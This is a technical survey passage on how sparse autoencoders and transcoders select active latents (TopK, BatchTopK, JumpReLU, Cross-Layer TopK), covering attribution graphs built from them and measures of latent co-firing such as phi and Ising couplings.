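The fixed threshold remains the usual practice. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, includes it in its definition of BatchTopK, and *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses it throughout. TopK autoencoders can have one too. According to *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (Yin, Townsend and colleagues, 2026), the TopK models released with SAEBench come with a threshold equal to the average kth largest pre-activation.

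### BatchTopK against TopK and JumpReLU

Bussmann and colleagues compared the three rules on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using dictionaries of 16,384 latents, a billion training tokens, and k at 16, 32 and 64. They chose JumpReLU's λ (0.02, 0.005 and 0.001) so that its L0 would match k. At every k, BatchTopK beat TopK and had a lower reconstruction error than JumpReLU. But when the reconstructions replaced the original activations, BatchTopK disturbed the language model's predictions less than JumpReLU only at k = 16. On GPT-2 small, it beat JumpReLU on both measures at all three values of k.

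The JumpReLU baselines may have been undertrained. They used the original window of 0.001, and training with the original recipe can take about 2 billion tokens, although Bussmann and colleagues used a learning rate about four times as high. The study did not test whether people could interpret the latents.

Later results also show small, mixed differences. Yin and colleagues list measurements for autoencoders with 4,096 latents on Pythia-160m, a small language model. TopK at an L0 of 160 had a slightly lower squared error than JumpReLU at 155 (0.0130 against 0.0134), but raised the language model's loss slightly more (0.125 against 0.116).

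Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that JumpReLU performed better than BatchTopK at high L0 on Gemma 2 2B. JumpReLU's thresholds also varied more between latents as L0 rose. They suspect that each latent's threshold moves close to the best cutoff for that latent, which BatchTopK's shared threshold cannot do. The main practical reason to use BatchTopK is therefore that it lets one choose L0 in advance without losing much quality.

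### The rules as penalties

ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK look like separate inventions, but Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, derive all three from sparse coding. Their tool is the proximal operator, which finds a compromise between staying close to a vector u and keeping a penalty r small:

prox_r(u) = the v that minimises ½‖v − u‖² + r(v)

Each step of ISTA ends by applying this operator with the L1 norm as the penalty, and another penalty R can take its place. Starting from z = 0 with a step size of 1, the first step is then

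z = prox_λR(Dᵀ(x − b))

Replacing Dᵀ and −Dᵀb with learned values again gives an encoder, and the penalty determines its selection rule. The table shows the results of applying three penalties to inputs A and B, with λ = 1, k = 2 and non-negative strengths.

| Penalty | Resulting rule | Code for A (5, 4, 3, 1) | Code for B (2, 0.5, 0.4, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of strengths (L1) | ReLU after subtracting λ | 4, 3, 2, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
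| Number of active latents (L0) | JumpReLU with threshold √(2λ) ≈ 1.41 | 5, 4, 3, 0 | 2, 0, 0, 0 |
| Zero for up to k active latents, infinite for more | TopK | 5, 4, 0, 0 | 2, 0.5, 0, 0 |

The threshold in the second row is √(2λ), where the previous section had √λ, because the squared error here has a factor of ½.

BatchTopK fits the same scheme if the limit applies to the whole batch. *Priors in Time* (2025) expresses the difference through Lagrange multipliers, which here act as a penalty on each active latent, set so that the limit holds. TopK has a separate penalty for each input, while BatchTopK has one for the whole batch. In the example, TopK's penalty is high enough on A to exclude a score of 3 and low enough on B to admit a score of 0.5.

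The L1 and L0 penalties are sums over latents, so their operators act on each score separately. With a limit on the number of active latents, whether one is active also depends on the others' scores. This analysis does not describe training, where W_enc need not come to equal Dᵀ and JumpReLU learns a different threshold for each latent, as if each had its own λ. All three rules also exclude negative strengths, a restriction that Zhu and colleagues later drop.

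If the rule is only a choice of penalty, some other function might work better than all three. Yin and colleagues tested this on Pythia-160m by learning the function, a ratio of two polynomials shared by all latents. When they started from a ReLU autoencoder with an L0 of 122, the squared error fell from 0.0260 to 0.0169, and the learned function developed a jump near zero. The same fine-tuning with the function frozen only reduced the error to 0.0254. When they started from JumpReLU and TopK, the error fell by just 2% and 5%. Changing how a rule treats each score seems to help little once the rule has a jump.

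### The rules as assumptions about data

In *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) summarise a geometric account that they develop in *Projecting Assumptions*. A projection replaces a vector with the nearest point in some permitted set. It is a proximal operator whose penalty is zero inside the set and infinite outside it. ReLU projects the scores onto the set of vectors with no negative entries. TopK projects them onto the set of vectors with no negative entries and at most k non-zero entries. JumpReLU uses two projections, one that determines whether each latent is on and one that gives its strength above the threshold.

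Fixing the number of active latents changes which inputs can activate each latent. A JumpReLU latent is active when w·x + b > θ, so the inputs that activate it all lie on one side of a flat boundary. A ReLU latent is the same with θ = 0. Either kind can respond to one feature alone only if a flat boundary separates the inputs with that feature from all the others. A TopK latent is active when its score is among the k highest. If we ignore the biases, doubling x doubles every score and leaves the ranking unchanged, so the latent's active region consists of wedges that spread out from the origin. The latent can therefore separate features by direction but not by strength.

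| Rule | What must separate a feature's inputs from the rest | Active latents per input |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | A flat boundary | Any number |
| JumpReLU | A flat boundary | Any number |
| TopK | Direction | k, always |
| BatchTopK, with its fixed threshold | A flat boundary | Any number, about k on average |

The last row follows because BatchTopK becomes a JumpReLU encoder after training. Its shared threshold adds the assumption that, if all atoms have length one, the weakest strength worth reporting is the same for every feature.

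*Priors in Time* derives a statistical model for BatchTopK that makes a further assumption explicit. In this model, the number of active latents on each input is independent of the other inputs, and every set of latents of that size is equally likely. The model therefore cannot represent latents that tend to fire together, although a trained encoder can still produce them.

*Projecting Assumptions* tests these claims on artificial data. One experiment has six clusters of points in a plane, spaced 60 degrees apart, at distances alternating between 1 and 3 from the origin. The near clusters lie inside the triangle formed by the far ones, so no straight line can separate a near cluster from all the far ones. Latents were scored by F1, which is 1 if a latent fires on every point of a cluster and on nothing else. ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached 1 on a far cluster but no more than 0.5 on a near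 one. TopK did only moderately well on both, though it should do better because the clusters differ in direction. This is possibly because the smallest k tested was 4, in a two-dimensional space.

One experiment used five generated clusters that varied in 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions, with about the same total variance. TopK, which fixes the number of active latents at k, explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's dimension. ReLU and JumpReLU used more latents on the higher-dimensional clusters and reached 80% on nearly all of them. The experiment did not include BatchTopK, which should also be able to vary the number of active latents. In a small language model trained on an artificial grammar, TopK likewise needed a different k for different parts of speech.

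Hindupur and colleagues also built an encoder, SpaDE, that has neither restriction. It scores each latent by the distance from x to a learned point, then projects the scores onto the non-negative vectors that sum to 1, which can have any number of non-zero entries. Its best latents reached an F1 of 1 on both near and far clusters. However, every point in these experiments belongs to exactly one cluster, and every word to one part of speech, whereas language model activations are thought to contain dozens of features at once. The experiments are therefore better evidence that a rule that doesn't match the data can miss a feature than that any particular rule suits language models.

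## How do transcoders choose their active latents?

Transcoders use the same selection rules as sparse autoencoders, but they predict the output of an MLP block, y = MLP(x), from its input x. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, gave the idea its first thorough test, using these equations:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

ŷ = W_dec z + b_dec

loss = ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

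In a transcoder, a latent's encoder row determines which inputs activate the latent, and its atom is what the latent adds to the block's output. A step of ISTA would compare the atoms with the target y, but the encoder receives only x, so it is no longer close to such a step. The encoder has to learn which inputs lead the MLP block to produce output in each atom's direction.

### Following a computation through the weights

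In a language model, every attention layer and MLP block adds its output to a running total for each token, called the residual stream, and later blocks read from this total. A latent with strength zᵢ and atom dᵢ adds zᵢdᵢ to the stream. If a latent in a later transcoder has encoder row wⱼ, its pre-activation on the same token receives a direct contribution of

zᵢ(dᵢ · wⱼ)

apart from the rescaling that the model applies before each block. With a strength of 2 and a dot product of 0.3, for example, the contribution is 0.6. The strength changes from input to input, but the dot product is a fixed property of the two latents.

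Sparse autoencoders provide no such fixed number, because a latent before an MLP block affects a latent after it through the block's neurons, and the size of the effect depends on how those neurons respond to the input. Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of a latent for Polish surnames that activates a later latent on one input. This doesn't show whether Polish surnames always activate the later latent, or whether English surnames would too.

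A transcoder's weights alone can reveal a latent's meaning. For one GPT-2 latent, the dot product of its encoder row with each token embedding in the vocabulary was highest for oglu, owsky, zyk, chenko and kowski. This suggests that the latent responds to surnames, mostly Polish ones.

The change of target does not seem to make latents harder to interpret. In a blind comparison on one layer of Pythia-410M, the team found a clear pattern in 41 of 50 transcoder latents and 38 of 50 sparse autoencoder latents. However, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that many transcoder latents are effectively single neurons.

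### Skip transcoders

While the same k latents stay active, a transcoder's output depends on x only through k weighted sums. An MLP block can respond to changes in x along many more directions. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, therefore add a linear path that bypasses the latents:

ŷ = W_dec TopK(W_enc x + b_enc) + W_skip x + b_dec

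The matrix W_skip starts at zero and has no sparsity constraint, so the latents only need to represent what a linear map cannot.

On Pythia-160M with k = 32, replacing an MLP block's output with the reconstruction raised the language model's loss by 1.10% for a sparse autoencoder, 1.23% for an ordinary transcoder and 0.73% for a skip transcoder. Paulo and colleagues also had a language model write an explanation of each latent, then tested whether the explanation predicts which texts activate it. Accuracy was 70.2% for the sparse autoencoder, 78.7% for the transcoder and 80.9% for the skip transcoder. The skip transcoder also did better than the sparse autoencoder on both measures on Gemma 2 2B. Its drawback is that no latents explain what passes through W_skip.

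### Cross-layer transcoders

Following a computation through a whole model requires a transcoder at every layer, and successive layers often contain near-copies of the same latent. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders produced a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen latents. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, shorten such paths with a cross-layer transcoder, whose latents read from one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

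zˡ = σ(W_encˡ xˡ)

ŷˡ = Σ_{j≤l} W_dec^{j→l} zʲ

Here l is the layer, and W_dec^{j→l} contains the vectors that layer j's latents write to layer l. The training loss includes the squared error summed over all layers. The original version uses JumpReLU for σ and Anthropic's tanh sparsity penalty.

A latent in the first layer of a 36-layer model has 36 decoder vectors, while a latent in the last layer has one. The whole transcoder needs 36 × 37 / 2 = 666 decoder matrices instead of 36. With 32,768 latents per layer and activation vectors of 4,096 entries, these matrices contain about 89 billion parameters, over ten times as many as an 8-billion-parameter language model. Smaller versions are practical to train. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained one with 65,536 latents per layer for the 16-layer Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours on eight GPUs.

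### Replacement models and attribution graphs

Replacing the MLP outputs with the transcoder's predictions gives a replacement model, in which attention works as before. The largest one that Ameisen and colleagues built for an 18-layer language model had 10 million latents. Its most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts, after the team excluded prompts that the original model got wrong or that were too easy for it. Small errors in early layers compound in later ones.

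To explain a particular output, the team therefore builds a local replacement model for a single prompt. They fix the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values in the original model. At every layer and token, they add the error, which is the true MLP output minus the prediction. The result matches the original model exactly on that prompt, and its only remaining nonlinearity is the selection rule. Each latent's pre-activation is then a sum of contributions from earlier nodes.

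An attribution graph displays these contributions as edges between nodes, which are the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the errors and the candidate next tokens. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes a graph for Gemma 2 2B on the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in". Latents for Texas become active first and then activate latents that promote the word Austin. Other paths run directly from Dallas to Austin.

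Such a graph is readable only if few latents are active. With 360 active latents per token, spread evenly over 36 layers, a 20-token prompt gives 7,200 latent nodes and about 13 million possible edges between them. Doubling the number of active latents would quadruple the possible edges. Researchers also prune the nodes that influence the output least, typically keeping about a tenth of all nodes. Lindsey and colleagues found that pruning and sparse selection work best together, and they recommend training with 5 to 10 times as many active latents as the final graph should have.

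Selection also determines which latents are missing from a graph. Ameisen and colleagues found latents in Claude 3.5 Haiku that promote declining to answer. Latents for well-known people and things suppress them. When this suppression makes the declining latents inactive, they do not appear in the graph, although their inactivity is part of the reason the model answers.

Two scores measure how much of a graph runs through latents rather than errors. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that starts from the prompt's tokens rather than from errors. The completeness score is the average share of each node's input that comes from non-error nodes, weighted by each node's influence on the output. Suppose the output gets 90% of its input from one latent and 10% from an error, and the latent gets 60% from the prompt and 40% from another error. The replacement score is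 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. The completeness score is (0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) / 1.9 = 0.76, which is higher because it counts all of the output's input from the latent, even though part of the latent's own input comes from an error.

Ameisen and colleagues compared a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million latents to separate transcoders with the same total number of latents. On one example prompt, the cross-layer transcoder's graph had a replacement score of 0.61, compared with 0.37 for the separate transcoders' graph, while the completeness scores were closer, at 0.80 and 0.78. On another prompt, the average path from input to output was 2.3 steps long in the cross-layer graph and 3.7 in the other. Averages over many prompts also favoured the cross-layer design. Its advantage is greater in the graphs than in the outputs. In an image model, *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*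 (2026) found that the two designs preserved accuracy about equally well.

Lindsey and colleagues tested whether skip transcoders could provide the same benefit with less compute. On GPT-2, their linear path reduced the reconstruction error but generally did not improve the replacement score, possibly because it also passes on errors from earlier layers. On Llama 3.2 1B, it gave some advantage, but less than a cross-layer transcoder did.

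### Why an equal budget for each layer is wasteful

The obvious way to use TopK with several layers is to keep the same number of latents in each. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin, 2026) keeps 32 latents per layer in transcoders trained to predict the next layer's code.

But some layers are much harder to approximate than others. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang et al., 2026) trained a cross-layer transcoder on Qwen3-8B-Base with 10 active latents in each of its 36 layers. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) was about 5–12% in the first few layers, over 40% in layers 15 to 19 and under 4% in the last. The tenth latent in the last layer can't be contributing much, while an eleventh in layer 16 might help considerably. Moving an active latent from an easy layer to a hard one lowers the total error if it reduces the hard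 layer's error by more than it increases the easy layer's.

BatchTopK is based on the same argument, applied to inputs instead of layers. JumpReLU already allows some layers to use more active latents and others fewer, because its penalty covers the active latents of all layers together, but it does not fix the total number.

### Cross-Layer TopK

Zhuo and colleagues' rule fixes the total number of active latents for each token and leaves their distribution over layers open. It has four steps:

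1. Each layer's encoder computes its pre-activations, and ReLU sets the negative ones to zero.
2. Each latent gets a selection score, which is its pre-activation times the length of all its decoder vectors joined end to end.
3. The rule pools the latents of all L layers and keeps the K with the highest selection scores, where K = L × k.
4. The chosen latents keep their pre-activations as strengths, and the decoder adds up what they write to each layer.

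Suppose a model has two layers and K = 1. A latent in layer 1 has a pre-activation of 1 and two decoder vectors, of lengths 0.6 and 0.8. Their joint length is √(0.6² + 0.8²) = 1, so the latent's selection score is 1 × 1 = 1. A latent in layer 2 has a pre-activation of 1.5 and one decoder vector of length 0.6, so its selection score is 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. The layer 1 latent stays on, with strength 1, although its pre-activation is lower.

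Multiplying by the length makes latents comparable. Without it, doubling a latent's encoder row and halving its decoder vectors could move it up the ranking without changing its output. The multiplication also favours early layers. If a latent writes a vector of length one to every layer it can reach, the joint length is 6 in layer 1 of a 36-layer model and 1 in layer 36.

The selection score measures how much a latent would write on its own. Like ordinary TopK, it doesn't subtract what stronger latents already account for, so two latents in different layers that write nearly the same thing can both take up places in the budget.

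Pooling also means that a latent in layer 3 can drop out because latents in layer 16 have high scores, even though layer 3 runs first. This is not a problem for an attribution graph, since the original model's activations are available at every layer. A replacement model that runs one layer at a time would need some other cutoff.

Lindsey and colleagues tried pooling in 2025 under the name "global" TopK, and their early results were about as good as with ordinary TopK. Zhuo and colleagues later provided the first systematic comparison.

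### The comparison on Qwen3-8B-Base

Four cross-layer transcoders, each with 32,768 latents per layer, were trained on 3.2 billion tokens. The three TopK variants had a final budget of K = 360 active latents per token, or 10 per layer on average, reduced from 3,600 over the first quarter of training. An auxiliary loss revived dead latents by applying the pooled selection to the dead latents of all layers.

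| Selection rule | Active latents per token | FVU | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.17% | 41.2% |
| Cross-layer BatchTopK, with thresholds | 289 | 29.04% | not given |
| TopK within each layer | 360 | 27.64% | 3.0% |
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.07% | 3.2% |
| Cross-layer BatchTopK, during training | 360 | 26.98% | 3.0% |

The cleanest comparison is between Cross-Layer TopK and TopK within each layer, because they differ only in how they select latents. The gain is 0.57 percentage points. Zhuo and colleagues also found that FVU falls in proportion to k^−0.13, so increasing the number of active latents by about 17%, from 360 to roughly 420, would have a similar effect.

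The much larger gap to JumpReLU is weaker evidence about the rule itself, because the team trained JumpReLU with the quadratic penalty from Gemma Scope 2 and a target L0 of 360. That penalty's slope is 36λ at 3,600 active latents but only about λ at 452, where the reconstruction loss kept L0 from falling further. Raising λ wasn't an easy fix, because many latents died when L0 fell too fast. Lindsey and colleagues, who used a tanh penalty on GPT-2, found that JumpReLU gave the best cross-layer transcoders, though it needed more tuning than TopK. The 41.2% of dead latents may therefore be due to this particular training recipe.

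A fixed budget also makes training faster. Exactly 360 latents are active for each token, so the program can fetch only their decoder vectors, without handling a number that changes from token to token. On 128 GPUs, a training step took 0.36 seconds instead of 1.03. Much of this gain came from dividing the decoder differently between the GPUs.

### Where the latents go

On average, Cross-Layer TopK assigned 12 to 14 latents each to most layers from 10 to 22, with a peak of 14.36 in layer 16, and only 0.90 to the last layer. Between layers 5 and 27, the number of latents had a correlation of 0.85 with each layer's FVU under equal budgets. JumpReLU had a similar profile and also peaked in layer 16, but its counts varied more across layers, from 1.35 to 28.49 latents.

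How hard a layer is to reconstruct only partly explains how many latents it receives. Layer 3 was easy to reconstruct but received 13.8 latents, probably because its latents can also help reconstruct 33 later layers. Several of the last layers had an FVU of around 25% under equal budgets but lost most of their latents, because latents from earlier layers already write to them.

Compared with equal budgets, FVU improved in 27 layers and got worse in the last nine. It fell by 1.3 to 1.6 points in layers 15 to 19 and rose by 2.2 points in layer 35. The average improved only slightly because the gains and losses partly cancelled out.

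### Why BatchTopK gets worse after training

Cross-layer BatchTopK ranks the latents of all layers and all tokens in a batch together. It is the most flexible of the four rules and had the lowest FVU during training, 26.98%. After training, fixed thresholds replaced the ranking, and FVU rose to 29.04%.

Zhuo and colleagues trace the problem to how they set the thresholds. Each latent's threshold is its smallest surviving strength in a batch, averaged over the batches in which it fires. Suppose the true cutoff is always 1, and a rare latent fires once in each of three batches, with strengths of 1.2, 2 and 4. Its threshold is the average of these, 2.4, which would exclude the first two activations. A common latent fires many times per batch, so its smallest surviving strength is usually close to 1, and so is its threshold.

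The thresholds of rare latents are therefore too high, and the number of active latents fell from 360 to 289. By the scaling law for k, a transcoder trained with 289 active latents should have an FVU of about 27.8%, so the drop in active latents explains less than half of the increase in FVU. The thresholds probably also remove the wrong activations.

Bussmann and colleagues' original BatchTopK method should suffer much less from this because all latents share one threshold. The natural equivalent here would be a shared threshold on the selection scores, but Zhuo and colleagues did not test one. Their result is stronger evidence against separate thresholds for rare latents than against BatchTopK.

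### Do better reconstructions give better graphs?

The team built attribution graphs for the same 100 prompts with each transcoder.

| Selection rule | Active latents per token | Replacement score | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| TopK within each layer | 360 | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Cross-layer BatchTopK, with thresholds | 289 | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 0.617 | 0.902 |

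Cross-Layer TopK had the best scores, and its lead over TopK within each layer cannot come from using more latents. But the improvement is modest, and 38% of the influence on the output still started from errors. JumpReLU came second on both scores despite its poor reconstructions. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this ranking to its larger number of active latents. FVU alone is therefore an unreliable guide to graph quality.

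A high replacement score also does not guarantee that the original model computes its output along the same path. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows this with a small model of logical operations whose true steps are known. The cross-layer transcoder can replace a computation of several steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts that gives the same result. Cross-Layer TopK training also encourages such shortcuts, because an active latent counts once toward the limit on active latents, however many layers it writes to. One early latent that writes both an intermediate result and the final answer counts as one, while separate latents for the two steps count as two.

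## What does it mean for latents to be correlated?

Some concepts tend to appear together, but none of the selection rules described so far uses this. Researchers use "correlated" for four different relations between latents, and whether the omission matters depends on which relation they mean.

### Four kinds of dependence

Two latents co-fire if they are active on the same inputs more often than chance. Latents for Paris and France would co-fire, since text about Paris is usually also about France. Latents can also fire together less often than chance, as those for Monday and Tuesday would.

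Overlap, the cosine similarity of two atoms, depends only on the decoder's weights, so computing it doesn't require running the network on text. *Llama Scope* (2024), a release of sparse autoencoders for the language model Llama-3.1-8B, contains a latent for historical events that harmed humanity. The atoms closest to that latent's atom belong to latents for wars, pandemics and similar disasters. But *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) points out that latents with similar atoms aren't necessarily active on the same tokens.

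Two latents can also depend on each other for a particular input. Java the island and Java the programming language may be unrelated across a large collection of text. But in a sentence that contains the word "Java", evidence for the language makes the island less likely because one meaning is enough to account for the word, an effect called explaining away.

Latents can also depend on each other across neighbouring tokens or image patches. When a latent for an opening quotation mark is active on one token, a latent for direct speech is likely to be active on the next, even if the two are never active on the same token. The standard loss does not account for this dependence. Mencattini and colleagues prove that shuffling the patches of an image does not change the loss.

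Co-firing and overlap can each occur without the other. For example, *A is for Absorption* (2024) uses artificial data with four perpendicular features, so the overlap between any two is zero. Yet one of these features appears only when another does, as "dog" implies "mammal".

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) provides the reverse case. It compared 22 latents for the beginnings of words, nearly all of them for "a" plus a particular second letter. These concepts exclude each other because no word has two different second letters. The median overlap between their atoms was still 0.14 in a dictionary of 32,768 latents, but only 0.008 in one of 131,072, so overlap depends on the dictionary as well as on the concepts.

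Across a whole dictionary, latents that fire together do tend to have related atoms. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) grouped about 16,000 latents for Gemma-2-2b by co-firing alone, then trained a classifier to predict a latent's group from its atom. The classifier did far better with the real atoms than with random ones. However, the paper counted two latents as co-firing if both were active anywhere in the same block of 256 tokens. When it used two groups, they roughly separated code and mathematics from English text. The result therefore shows that latents for the same kind of document have related directions, but it provides little evidence about pairs that fire on the same token.

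### The independence assumption in the loss

The usual loss follows from a simple probability model. Suppose an activation vector is x = Dz plus Gaussian noise with variance σ² in each entry, and each strength has a Laplace distribution with scale s:

p(x | z) ∝ exp(−‖x − Dz‖² / 2σ²)

p(z) = ∏ᵢ (1/2s) exp(−|zᵢ| / s)

The distribution p(z) is the prior, which describes how likely each code is before anyone sees x. Maximum a posteriori estimation picks the code that is most probable given x, which is the one with the largest p(x | z)p(z). Taking the negative logarithm and multiplying by 2σ² turns this into minimising

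‖x − Dz‖² + (2σ²/s) Σᵢ |zᵢ|

apart from a constant. This is the squared error with an L1 penalty, where λ = 2σ²/s. If strengths cannot be negative, only the constant changes.

The prior is a product with one factor per latent, so the latents are independent under it, and it assigns no extra probability to plausible combinations. A code with Paris at strength 2 and France at 1 has a penalty of 3λ, the same as a code with Paris at 2 and plumbing at 1. If both codes reconstruct x equally well, they have the same loss.

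Giving each latent its own scale, as *Learning Sparse Codes with Entropy-Based ELBOs* (2023) does, would not solve this. France could then be more common than plumbing, but it would still be no more likely when Paris is present than when Paris is absent.

Expanding the squared error shows where latents do interact. For two atoms of length one, the only term that contains both strengths is

2z₁z₂(d₁ · d₂)

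In this model, all dependence between latents for a given input therefore comes from overlap. If the atoms are perpendicular, the overlap term is zero and the best strength of each latent does not depend on the other's. A prior that favoured certain pairs would add a second interaction, based on how often the latents fire together.

The Laplace prior is not the only way to justify the L1 penalty. *Representation Learning* (2012) notes that other Bayesian interpretations fit the same training criterion. The derivation shows which assumptions would justify the loss, but not that anyone holds them or that activations satisfy them.

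### Why the codes can still be correlated

Codes can be correlated even when the prior treats the latents as independent. Suppose the atoms for Paris and France are perpendicular, their true strengths are 2 and 3, and λ = 1. The best code has strengths of 1.5 and 2.5, because the penalty subtracts λ/2 from each. If the two concepts appear together on most inputs, their latents are active together on most inputs. The penalty has no term for the pair, so whether they are active together depends on x.

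The prior matters more when the evidence is weak. If France has a true strength of only 0.4, the best code leaves it out, since λ = 1 removes anything below 0.5, even when Paris is strongly present and makes France almost certain. A prior that captured this correlation would lower the cutoff for France when Paris is present. Correlated concepts can also change which atoms training finds, for example through absorption, where one latent takes over part of another's role.

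With a TopK budget, the prior is no longer exactly a product. As in the BatchTopK model from *Priors in Time*, every set of k latents is equally likely, and the active ones have independent, uniformly distributed strengths. Each active latent takes up one of the k places, which makes every other latent slightly less likely to be active. With k = 64 and 32,768 latents, the probability that a given latent is active is 64/32,768, or 0.195%. If another latent is known to be active, that probability falls to 63/32,767, or 0.192%.

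This competition is the same for every pair, so the TopK prior doesn't make Paris with France more likely than Paris with plumbing either. The limit of k active latents can still matter a great deal on an actual input. A weak France latent can be included without displacing another latent while fewer than k are active, but once k are active it has to displace one. The L0 penalty used with JumpReLU is a sum over latents, so its prior is a product of one factor per latent.

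### Measuring co-firing

Raw counts of co-firing are misleading because common latents often fire together by chance. If latents i and j are active on shares pᵢ and pⱼ of the tokens, independence predicts that both are active on a share pᵢpⱼ. The phi coefficient measures the departure from this:

φ = (pᵢⱼ − pᵢpⱼ) / √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)pⱼ(1 − pⱼ))

Here pᵢⱼ is the share of tokens on which both latents are active. Another common measure, Jaccard similarity, is the number of tokens on which both are active divided by the number on which at least one is. The table shows these measures for three invented pairs.

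| Pair | Each fires on | Both fire on | Expected by chance | Jaccard | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, independent | 30% | 9% | 9% | 0.18 | 0 |
| Rare, often together | 1% | 0.5% | 0.01% | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| Rare, almost never together | 1% | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 0.00005 | −0.01 |

The independent pair has by far the highest raw count. Jaccard similarity only partly corrects for base rates and still gives this pair 0.18. φ corrects for them fully, but it stays close to zero even when two rare latents almost never fire together. The last pair fires together a hundred times less often than expected by chance, yet its φ is only −0.01.

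Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom measured how often pairs of latents fired on the same token in GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2b, and compared this with the rate expected by chance. The observed rates varied more than they would if latents fired independently, with many pairs firing together much less often than expected and some more often. The team then linked latents with a high Jaccard similarity and found that most latents were isolated, while a small fraction formed clusters. The number of isolated latents depends partly on the method, because the team raised the cutoff for a link until no cluster had more than 200 members. An isolated latent can therefore still depend on others at a level below the cutoff.

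The clusters show why two latents might fire together on one token. In Gemma-2-2b, a latent for "some of" and one for "all of" were both active on phrases in between, which went from "many of" to "almost all of" as the balance shifted towards "all of". Here the combination carries a meaning of its own. In GPT-2 Small, latents for different senses of "how" were active together when the sense was ambiguous, which may reflect the language model's uncertainty.

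Clarke and colleagues also found less co-firing in larger dictionaries, across sizes from 768 to 49,152 latents for GPT-2 Small. Part of this decline is arithmetic, because the number of active latents per token levelled off at about 30, so the average pair must fire together less often as the dictionary grows. But pairs that fired together more often than chance also became less common, which is better evidence that narrower latents are more independent.

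In *MetaSAEs*, Levinson (2026) measured φ for about 209 million pairs of latents in a larger language model, GPT-2 large. The autoencoder used BatchTopK, whose selection of latents depends on the batch, so Levinson first gave each latent a fixed threshold. The average absolute value of φ was about 0.0023.

An average of 0.0023 is compatible with widespread mutual exclusion because the latents fire rarely. With 64 of 20,480 active on an average token, a typical latent fires on about 0.3% of tokens, and two such latents that never fire together have a φ of about −0.003. The average therefore does not show that the latents are nearly independent.

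Levinson also tested whether changing the atoms changes co-firing, by penalising atoms that a small second autoencoder could easily rebuild. Average |φ| was 7.5% lower than in an ordinary autoencoder, but only about 2% lower than the average of 0.00215 across four other ordinary autoencoders.

### Ising couplings

Even a measure that corrects for base rates mixes direct and indirect dependence. Suppose a latent for Python code is active on 10% of tokens. Two other latents each fire on 20% of those tokens and on 0.1% of the rest, independently of each other within each group. Over all tokens, these two fire together about nine times as often as chance, although once we know whether the Python latent is active, knowing whether one of them fires doesn't help us predict the other.

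Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, address this with the Ising model from statistical physics. They set sᵢ to +1 if latent i is active and −1 if it is not, and fit

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ_{i<j} Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σᵢ hᵢsᵢ)

The field hᵢ accounts for how often latent i fires. The coupling Jᵢⱼ describes the dependence between latents i and j given the states of all the others. If every coupling is zero, the latents are independent. In the Python example, the other two latents each have a positive coupling with the Python latent and zero coupling with each other.

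For two latents on their own, the coupling is a quarter of the logarithm of their odds ratio:

J = ¼ ln(p₁₁p₀₀ / p₁₀p₀₁)

The subscripts show which of the two latents are active. In the table, the rare pair that often fires together has J = 1.32, and the rare pair that almost never fires together has J = −1.16. Couplings therefore show mutual exclusion that is barely visible in φ.

Fitting the model is hard. A dictionary of m latents has 2^m possible patterns of activity, and the exact likelihood requires a sum over all of them. *Minimax entropy* (2025) calls the problem of finding the parameters "notoriously difficult". Bhalla and colleagues instead maximise a pseudo-likelihood, which predicts each latent from all the others:

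P(sᵢ = +1 | the others) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2(hᵢ + Σⱼ Jᵢⱼsⱼ)))

They then group latents with strong couplings, whether positive or negative.

### Couplings and concept manifolds

The team uses these groups to look for manifolds, here meaning the curved, low-dimensional shapes that activations form for a concept that varies continuously. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the days of the week form a circle and temperatures lie along a curve. A sparse autoencoder could represent such a shape in three ways, each with its own pattern of couplings.

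| Regime | How the latents represent the manifold | Couplings within the group |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | A small, fixed group is active everywhere on it, with varying strengths | Mostly positive |
| Shattering | Each latent covers its own part, such as one day | Mostly negative |
| Dilution | Many latents cover overlapping parts | Mixed |

Neither capture nor shattering requires similar atoms. In capture, atoms that always fire together can be perpendicular, so a search based on overlap would miss the group.

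If an encoder's strengths are non-negative, capturing a circle can also take more than the two atoms that span its plane. Non-negative combinations of two atoms reach only the wedge between them, so a circle centred on the offset b needs at least three. A sparse code would normally use no more than two of these at a time.

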